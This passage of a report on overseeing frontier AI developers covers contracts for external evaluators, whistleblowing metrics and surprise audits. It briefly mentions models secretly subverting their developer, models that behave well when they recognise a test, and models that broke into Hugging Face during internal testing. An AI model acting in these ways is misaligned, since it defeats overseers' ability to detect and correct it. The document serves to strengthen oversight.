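| Median time to closure, and age of the oldest open case | Cases stay open until after the release | The question needs new experiments |
| Share of reports that investigators confirm | Almost none | Staff report early, with little evidence |
| Departures within a year of reporting | Reporters leave more often than colleagues | They had already planned to leave |
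| Questions about sharing, and time to answer | Staff have stopped asking | The rules are clear |
| Staff who fear the consequences of reporting | The share is high or rising | A dispute elsewhere has made people anxious |

A developer may receive few internal reports because staff take their concerns elsewhere. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. If a developer's staff keep talking to the press but its hotline receives no reports, the board should suspect a problem with the hotline.

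The departure figure should be interpreted carefully because the numbers are small. Suppose eight people report concerns in a year and three of them leave, at a company where one employee in ten normally leaves. If reporting made no difference, three or more of the eight would leave about 4 per cent of the time. This is a good reason for a director to read the three files and speak to the people who left, but it does not prove retaliation. Managers can also push reporters out of safety work while keeping them at the company, so the board should count transfers and lost access as well.

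## Choosing, paying and contracting external reviewers

Letting employees talk to an outside evaluator achieves little if the evaluator's contract keeps the findings secret, or if the evaluator has to please the developer to get the next contract. In a randomised experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. The experiment provides stronger evidence than any of the studies of friendship.

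### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state already barred auditors from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment that changed this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, these factories had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff later repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate. The remaining factories continued to hire their own auditors.

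Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were also more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

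The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The dirtiest ones made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the pool or the repeat measurements. Chimneys are also easier to check than AI models. A second engineer measuring the same smoke should get a similar number, but two competent reviewers may disagree in good faith about whether Heron's safeguards are good enough. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory after a bad report, whereas a developer may suffer only embarrassment. The result for auditors therefore applies to AI better than the result for pollution. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has much the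 same motive as the auditors in Gujarat, but an honest report on Heron may not get Heron fixed.

### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also spoke in favour of the idea.

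Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The number later passed 200. The signatories asked for:

- evaluators who control their own reports, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on the findings;
- several evaluators with different expertise, free to publish their disagreements;
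- openness about methods, access and contract terms, direct contact with the board, and redactions that are narrow and limited in time;
- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report;
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories work for evaluators that would gain business and influence from these terms. But the terms would also require the evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and turn down other work for the developers.

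Anthropic and OpenAI had announced seven arrangements by the end of November.

| Reviewer | Developer | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or legally privileged material; architecture normally closed |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve publication |
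| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Model tests, simulated attacks and safeguards | Anthropic pays; reporting terms unsettled in October |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run only; a second assessment is not final |
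| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No public results on internal models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and engineers' software rewards its successes.)

Only METR's team at Anthropic has access close to what the two chief executives promised. CNA reported in October that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access at OpenAI as "not comparable" to an employee's.

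Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners and the fact that it invited them voluntarily, but calls the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the partners. A gradual start makes sense with a new evaluator, which first has to show that it can keep secrets. That excuse is weaker for METR, which has tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4 in 2023.

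### Selection

A developer can choose its reviewers itself, have an independent body approve its choices, or let that body choose. OpenAI chose its four evaluators and also vets individuals. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much control.

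Anyone who handles unreleased models should expect a background check, but a developer could also use the check to exclude a researcher who has embarrassed it in the past. The contract should therefore list the permitted grounds for refusing someone and require the developer to give its reason in writing. The evaluator should be free to publish how many people the developer refused.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the formal reviewers of the company's Risk Reports. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must know a lot about tests for dangerous AI and how such tests can mislead, and they must have reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of a reviewer to avoid is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

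METR and Accenture have opposite weaknesses as reviewers of Anthropic. Accenture, a huge consulting firm, could easily survive losing Anthropic's favour, but the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. This appears to break the open letter's rule against reviewers having other significant business with the developer. METR sells nothing to Anthropic, but much of its work depends on access that developers grant. According to the French technology site Clubic, critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also doubt METR's independence because it and Anthropic both have ties to the AI safety movement.

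Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would be difficult because few organisations can assess a frontier model. But Heron's developer could ask an outside body to keep a list of qualified evaluators. The developer could remove any with a documented security problem or conflict of interest, and the body would choose two of the rest at random. If only three remained, the developer could guess which would be chosen, but it could not pick the most lenient.

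### Payment

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." The developer can pay the evaluator directly, the evaluator can raise its own money, or a third party can collect money from developers and pay the evaluator.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of its work. Tom's Guide reports that each company plans to spend $1 billion or more on AI safety over five years. Direct payment can get work started quickly and fund a large team, but the same arrangement corrupted Gujarat's auditors. Similarly, in Short and colleagues' study of factory audits, auditors recorded about 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. A fee that does not depend on the result would not solve this, since Gujarat's auditors gave lenient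 readings without a bonus for doing so.

METR and Transluce raise their own money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing, devices and workspace. This support gives developers something to withhold, although it does not enrich anyone and an outsider can hardly study an unreleased model without the developer's computers. Evaluators funded by donations may also have too few staff and can come to depend on a foundation instead.

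Anthropic itself thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work. Such a fund would come closest to the Gujarat pool. Each developer could contribute according to its revenue, and the fund would pay a fixed fee for each review, high enough to cover thorough work. It could also pay a second evaluator to repeat a fifth of the first one's tests, chosen at random. If the first evaluator had slanted 5 of 40 results, a recheck of 8 would have about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Rechecking would work best for results that a computer can reproduce. The second evaluator could not reproduce judgements in this way and could only say whether the evidence supports them.

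Nobody has set up such a fund. Until somebody does, Heron's developer could pay the whole fee into an account held by a third party before the work starts, so that a bad finding cannot affect the payment.

### Scope

The contract's scope clause determines which question the reviewer answers. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment: confirming the developer's own work, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. Transluce is mainly confirming OpenAI's work, by checking whether the company's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire is mainly supplying expertise. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and repair problems during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. Such work may make models safer, but readers should not count it as an independent check.

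Apollo Research organises its review around claims. Its team of six will spend four months testing four of them:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

This method makes clear what evidence would count against the developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes it as a general design. However, the method can miss a dangerous subject that no claim covers. An evaluator working on Heron should therefore have the right to add claims and to report any serious problem it finds outside the agreed scope.

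A scope can also be too narrow from the start. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to review only the methods of one set of experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, so a narrow review can be productive, but it can't support a broad conclusion. OpenAI admits in a footnote that METR's present assignment is "less expansive" than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed, though METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

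According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assignments at OpenAI covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission because all four evaluators could report good results while OpenAI's release committee ignored the evidence it had.

### Access

Anthropic has three tiers of access for external evaluators, each tied to publication rights. At the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates narrow questions with whatever access the company chooses to give. At the middle tier, it gets more access and can publish without approval. The top tier adds access like an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator there. Anthropic starts newer partners at lower tiers until it knows they are competent and can keep secrets. SecureBio, now at the lowest tier, may move up after its current review.

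Heron's developer could copy this system, but it should write down what an evaluator must do to be promoted and by when. Otherwise the prospect of promotion gives evaluators another reason to soften their criticism.

OpenAI offers its evaluators some of the same resources as its researchers. Depending on the assignment, these include snapshots of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, according to ITPro. OpenAI may refuse Apollo Research information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. NPR called this a glaring omission. Evaluators could learn from the messages which problems the engineers worry about.

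The companies mainly fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. This is reasonable, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Reuters, the measures discussed in October included having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But staff are unlikely to speak freely while a colleague watches, and an evaluator that may serve only one developer at a time depends on it completely.

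A better solution is to separate people instead of organisations. METR's embedded team at Anthropic keeps its work from METR colleagues, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The team normally can't see architectural details, but Anthropic says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when they really matter.

Access clauses should also guarantee enough computing power and complete records. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test of hacking ability in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved a model's performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so an evaluator with a low token limit could easily call a dangerous model safe. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face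 break-in, but they needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. A contract could require the developer to certify that its records are complete apart from any omissions it lists.

### Staff interviews

External reviewers' access to staff can range from written answers to free conversation with any employee. For METR's review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees (METR). Anthropic now encourages its staff to share information with the embedded METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks.

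OpenAI is much stricter. Apollo Research may talk to employees on an approved list, but if anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Evaluators can ask OpenAI to add people to the list, but an engineer with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to wait for the company's permission. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees.

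Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off Heron's monitoring for two weeks in May. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. Should OpenAI decline, Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.

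This rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be wrong and a rumour in an official report could do real damage. But it also gives the developer a say over findings that left no written trace. A fairer version would give the developer five working days to confirm or correct a statement, after which the evaluator could publish it as unconfirmed, without naming the employee.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October have criticised the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni recalls watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, but they also worked closely with METR's inquiry into the break-in and know how much an evaluator can miss.

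### Publication and redaction

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

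Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it routinely redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether the redactions were major. These replies are compatible with much of the story, since a company can control a report by defining what is confidential, without approving every sentence.

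The agreements announced since then are clearer. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

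Transluce has editorial control too, but it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally, so Transluce could not have told the public what it found in them. OpenAI presumably wants to keep rivals from learning about its next product. The full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on them, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so. A compromise would be to delay publication until the model's release or for 90 days, whichever came first.

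Some material should stay secret. A report on Heron that explained how to get past its biology filters would help people who want to misuse the model. But the same facts can be both trade secrets and evidence of danger, a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. A design that hides a model's reasoning would be an example.

A contractual right to object to redactions may protect a report less than it seems to, because the evaluator may choose not to use it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several developers, METR to its credit disclosed that companies had removed some interesting details that supported its key claims, without a specific note to readers. METR had set a high bar for contesting redactions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

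The developer should therefore have to justify each redaction, so that the evaluator does not have to start a dispute. For Heron, the contract could allow ten working days for redaction requests, each citing one item from a closed list. A person acceptable to both sides would settle disputes within another five days. The report would mark every redaction and state whether the missing text affects the conclusion. Transluce's agreement has no such neutral person, but Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This is better than leaving the decision to the manager whose work is under review.

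### When Anthropic must have its Risk Reports reviewed

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". The Trust can ask for a public or a private review. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress, roughly doubling its pace. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide alone that a report is significantly redacted.

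The logic is that outsiders can check an unredacted report for themselves, but without the model or the logs they can check only its reasoning. A report on a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen but fell short of the research threshold would also not require a review, unless the Trust asked for one.

Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. If the board got a report on Heron on 1 June, the reviewers would have it by 8 June and would be asked to publish their comments by 8 July. The chief executive and the officer would normally have approved the plans before 1 June, so the review could influence only later decisions. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

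Thirty days may also be optimistic. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report on 20 October and 5 November (METR), at least seven and nine weeks after the report, although the formal timetable may not have applied to these reviews.

The rules on redaction are better. Reviewers receive the full report except for what Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights. They publish their opinion on whether the redactions are justified and whether any affect their disagreements with the company. They may criticise how Anthropic behaved during the review, but may not reveal confidential information. SecureBio has less freedom in its current work on the August report because evaluators at its tier need approval to publish. Anthropic presumably does not treat that work as a formal review under the policy.

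### Termination

Short contracts give a developer most of the power of dismissal, because it can decline to renew them. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, and the two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the second period of access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluator Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

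METR and Redwood Research admitted feeling this pressure after the Hugging Face inquiry. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. In its pilot earlier in 2026, METR offered companies a "silent exit", which let them withdraw without publicity. This may have persuaded cautious companies to take part, but it also meant readers could not know whether a company had left because of a bad result.

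For Heron, a contract could cover four major releases, or about 15 months at the usual pace. The developer could end it early only for a listed reason, such as a serious leak, and only after the board committee had heard the evaluator. If it did, the evaluator would keep its fee, finish its report on the evidence it already had and announce that the contract had ended. The contract should also rule out lawsuits over unflattering conclusions.

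An evaluator is harder to intimidate if it can work without a contract. METR has tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) would call only such work "third-party" and contracted research "second-party". By that definition, all seven arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are second-party, even if their terms are good.

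### AEF-1 and the AI Assurance Levels

Evaluators would have a stronger negotiating position if they all insisted on the same terms. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. The Forum lists METR, SecureBio and Transluce among the standard's early users. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers can compare them with the conditions of other reviews.

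The standard is voluntary, and an evaluator can report that a condition was not met and carry on. SecureBio still tested Astra in four days. But a developer that refuses a published minimum has to explain why, which it would not have to do if each evaluator negotiated alone.

Brundage and colleagues address a different problem in *Frontier AI Auditing*, namely how much confidence a review can justify. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

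- **Level 1:** a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides.
- **Level 2:** a longer audit with much more non-public evidence, which also examines how the company makes decisions.
- **Level 3:** an audit deep enough to rule out most serious deception by the company.
- **Level 4:** continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries hard to deceive the auditor.

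They recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The two highest levels need methods that do not exist yet. The OpenAI pilots seem closest to level 1, because the company chooses most of the evidence and the subjects are narrow. METR's work at Anthropic could reach level 2 if the team examines decisions as well as models.

Anthropic's tiers describe what an evaluator may see and publish. They can't replace these levels, which describe how wrong the evaluator's conclusion could still be. For example, an evaluator with top-tier access but only a week to use it would not provide much assurance.

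### A contract for Heron, clause by clause

| Clause | Weak form | Strong form | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer picks the evaluator and can reject individuals without a reason | An outside body picks from a qualified list; the developer may object only on listed grounds | The developer shops for a lenient reviewer |
| Payment | The developer pays after it has seen the report | A pool pays a fixed fee, or a third party holds the fee from the start | The evaluator softens findings to get paid |
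| Scope | The developer names the questions | Both agree the claims in advance; the evaluator can add more and report any serious danger | A good result on a harmless question hides a dangerous one |
| Access | The developer decides on each request | Access like a senior risk assessor's, with a short closed list of exceptions, guaranteed computing power and certified records | The evaluator misses a danger because evidence is missing |
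| Staff interviews | Approved staff only, with the company's consent to use what they say | Private talks with anyone; the company has five days to correct a statement | Employees' warnings never reach the report |
| Publication | The developer approves the text | The evaluator publishes on a fixed date, and results on internal models follow within 90 days | The developer buries or delays a bad report |
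| Redaction | Anything "confidential" | Closed list, a reason for each cut, a neutral person for disputes and a public note on the effect | Secrecy about products hides evidence of risk |
| Termination | Short contract, renewed at the developer's wish | Fixed term over several releases; early end only for listed breaches, after a board hearing | Fear of losing access shapes the findings |

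## Planning a surprise audit

Even with a good contract, an evaluator who announces a visit may find that the company has tidied up first. For example, managers at Heron's developer might fill in missing approvals the week before the auditors come. They can't time this in a surprise audit, because the people under audit don't know the date, the sample or the subject in advance.

A surprise audit keeps people from preparing for it, but does little to uncover what they always hide. If two managers always decide on releases by phone and write nothing down, an auditor who arrives without warning will find the same tidy files as one who gave six months' notice. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will also pass a surprise test. Auditors have to look for such problems in other ways, for example by comparing records that no single person controls.

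### Unknown date, unknown sample, unknown subject

Hiding the audit date prevents last-minute repairs. Secrecy matters most for things a company can fix overnight, such as whether anybody answers the alarms from Heron's monitoring system.

Hiding the sample is easier because the visit need not be secret. The developer may know that auditors are coming on 1 June, but if it does not know which of 200 release files they will open, it has to repair or fake all 200, which takes far more work and leaves more traces.

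Hiding the subject of an audit stops a company from cleaning up only the area under review. The auditors might look at release approvals, the monitoring of AI agents, or who can copy Heron's files. But each subject needs different specialists, and their arrival would reveal the subject, so the auditors have to keep several on call.

An audit on a randomly chosen date is a surprise only if the date stays secret. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) includes a test schedule that picks 4 of 12 rounds at random and discloses them, and a variant that keeps them secret. A developer that draws its audit dates at random in January and then enters them in a shared calendar has a disclosed schedule.

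Few proposals for auditing AI developers seem to include surprise audits. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers reviews at the company's discretion, at regular intervals or after set events. It warns that companies free to choose the timing may schedule reviews only when their compliance looks good. Gomez and colleagues discuss yearly, quarterly, ad hoc and continuous internal audits. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic reviews with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes.

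Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, at a time the evaluator chooses, as one of four options for embedded evaluators, but they recommend continuous assessment instead. Evaluators who are always on site gain little from keeping an audit's date secret, though they can still keep its sample and subject secret.

It is unclear whether any AI law or developer provides for audits without notice. Anthropic's policy schedules an outside check of procedure about once a year. Charnock and colleagues quote a passage from SB 315, an Illinois measure, that requires large developers to commission a compliance audit every year but sets no rule about notice.

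### What people do when they know the schedule

Air pollution in the United States shows how people respond to a published schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring stations run only one day in six, on dates that it publishes before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored days with unmonitored ones. Particulate pollution near the stations was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and was close to zero when its air had been good. There was no detectable gap around stations that measured every day.

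Local governments may have helped coordinate the cuts, since they were 10 per cent more likely on monitoring days to issue public warnings about bad air, which ask people to pollute less. The time to expect similar efforts at an AI developer would be when a model is close to a danger threshold.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reported a gap of about 9 per cent at stations that measure fine particles one day in three. The analysis did not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific station. But among the stations with worse air on unscheduled days, 18 per cent would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if those days had counted. The inspectors recommended restricting who receives the schedule, and the EPA agreed.

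Unlike these two studies, *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) tested the effect of changing inspection schedules, in a randomised trial with Chile's fisheries agency. Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September. The researchers varied the predictability and frequency of street market inspections, and sent people posing as customers to find out who was still selling hake.

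Predictable inspectors' visits did not work well. Vendors hid the hake, or kept it on ice and said it was caught in August, when fishing was legal. Unpredictable visits cut illegal sales much more. Visiting more often backfired, because vendors learned the inspectors' routine faster.

A surprise can also wear off within hours. Inspectors in Las Vegas often check more than one restaurant in the same casino or shopping mall during a visit. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) found that they gave a restaurant 21 per cent more penalty points and cited 31 per cent more critical violations when they inspected it first than when they inspected the same restaurant later in a visit. In the later inspections, staff had presumably heard that an inspector was in the building.

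### Evidence from hospitals and workplaces

Even when an inspection is a surprise, people change their behaviour once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced unannounced visits in 2006. Among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, 7.03 per cent of those admitted during an inspection week between 2008 and 2012 died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

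These figures cover 1,984 hospitals. It is not clear what the staff did differently, because infections and other measures of safety did not change significantly. But the improvement disappeared after the inspectors left, so anyone who only watched the staff at work that week would have seen the hospitals doing better than usual. Auditors at an AI developer should therefore rely mainly on records made before they arrived.

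The most direct comparison of announced and unannounced inspections found no benefit from surprise. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to an announced or unannounced inspection. They gave every hospital the date of a meeting about the results, which implied an inspection two days earlier. They then inspected 12 of them about three months before the expected date.

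The hospitals met 96.0 per cent of the requirements on surprise visits and 96.5 per cent on announced ones. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, and the confidence interval ran from 2.5 points worse on surprise visits to 1.3 points better. A small effect is therefore still possible, but the 5-point difference the researchers had planned for is very unlikely.

But the Danish hospitals had little reason to prepare, because their results would not be published or affect their accreditation, whereas the Chilean vendors faced penalties. This probably explains much of the difference between the two trials. A developer waiting to release Heron would be closer to the vendors' position. Since July 2023, Australia has required hospitals to accept assessments at short notice, such as 48 hours. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation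 Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, still found little evidence on whether this works.

The evidence that inspections themselves do some good is better. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar workplaces that it had not. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2.1 to 17.7 per cent, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. A US Department of Labor review of the same title rated the causal evidence as moderate, because the researchers had to select the comparison group themselves. The study compared inspection with no inspection, so it cannot show whether surprise inspections work better than announced ones.

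In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the improvement appeared to last at least five years. He also said that the researchers had counted insurance claims instead of using companies' injury logs because inspectors often make companies keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise even when a workplace becomes safer. If Heron's developer records more incidents in the months after an audit, its board should check whether the logging has improved before concluding that safety has got worse.

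### The chance of catching a lapse

Suppose Heron's developer made 200 releases last year, counting small updates, and 10 of them skipped review. Auditors open 20 files at random. The chance that the first file is clean is 190 in 200. If it is, the chance that the second is also clean is 189 in 199, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a 34 per cent chance that every file is clean, so the auditors would catch at least one skipped review about 66 per cent of the time.

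| Files opened | Chance of a catch if 10 of 200 skipped review | Chance of a catch if 2 of 200 skipped review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 19% |
| 40 | 90% | 36% |
| 60 | 97% | 51% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

A clean sample is limited evidence that every release was reviewed. Even if 26 of the 200 releases had skipped review, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. Software can check every release for a missing approval, so the auditors should use their sample for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the release committee saw the worst results.

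Suppose audits happen at random at a constant rate, averaging four a year, and somebody switches off Heron's monitoring for 30 days. The expected number of audits in that period is 4 × 30/365, or 0.33. The chance of none is e^(−0.33), where e is about 2.718, which gives 72 per cent. An audit would therefore catch the lapse about 28 per cent of the time.

Doubling the number of audits to eight a year would raise this to 48 per cent. Keeping records would help more. If the lapse is visible in the logs and the developer keeps them for 90 days, an audit could find it up to 90 days after it ends. This extends the period in which an audit could detect the lapse from 30 days to 120, and raises the chance to 73 per cent without any extra audits.

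These figures hold only if auditors recognise every lapse they see. If they recognised only half, the 28 per cent would fall to 15 per cent.

### The inspection game

In game theory, a contest between an inspector and someone tempted to break a rule is called an inspection game. Heron's team can do the review or skip it, and the auditor can audit or stay away. If the auditor always audits, the team always does the review, and the audits start to seem wasteful. If the auditor then stays away, the team starts skipping reviews. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side does best by being unpredictable.

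Suppose the team saves 10 days by skipping the review but loses 40 days if it is caught, because it has to withdraw Heron and test it again. If p is the chance of an audit, the team gains 10 × (1 − p) days on average by skipping and loses 40 × p. These are equal when p is 20 per cent. In general, the break-even chance is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the chance of an audit is higher than that, a team that cares only about its own time has no reason to skip the review.

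The auditor has a break-even point too. If an audit takes 5 days and catching a skipped review is worth 50 days, auditing is worthwhile only when the team skips more than 10 per cent of reviews. An auditor who decided afresh each time would stop auditing whenever the team skipped fewer than that, so in equilibrium the team would skip about 10 per cent.

A board can do better by committing in advance to audit, say, a quarter of releases, regardless of recent results. It should announce the rate, because the team has to know it to be deterred by it, but keep secret which releases it will audit.

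If audits follow a fixed calendar, the team knows when it can skip review without being caught. Picking one random date per quarter doesn't fully solve this, because after an audit on 10 January the team knows there won't be another until April. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a "memoryless" plan, in which past inspections do not affect the chance of another. To average four audits a year, someone could hold a draw each working morning with a 1 in 63 chance of an audit. The drawback is that audits would be unevenly spaced, with about a 14 per cent chance of none in any given six months.

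The chance of an audit does not have to be the same for every release. Just before an important launch, skipping the review might save 40 days instead of 10, and the break-even chance would rise to 50 per cent. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that randomly allocated federal workplace inspections led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years. It estimated that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by targeting the workplaces where inspections would help most. A developer should give risky releases a higher chance of an audit, but every release should have some chance of one.

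### Preparing and carrying out the audit

The board has to authorise the chief audit executive beforehand to start an audit without telling management. It can do this by passing a resolution under the audit charter, and it can name a director to settle disputes on the day. Otherwise, the first manager to object could delay the audit until it is no longer a surprise.

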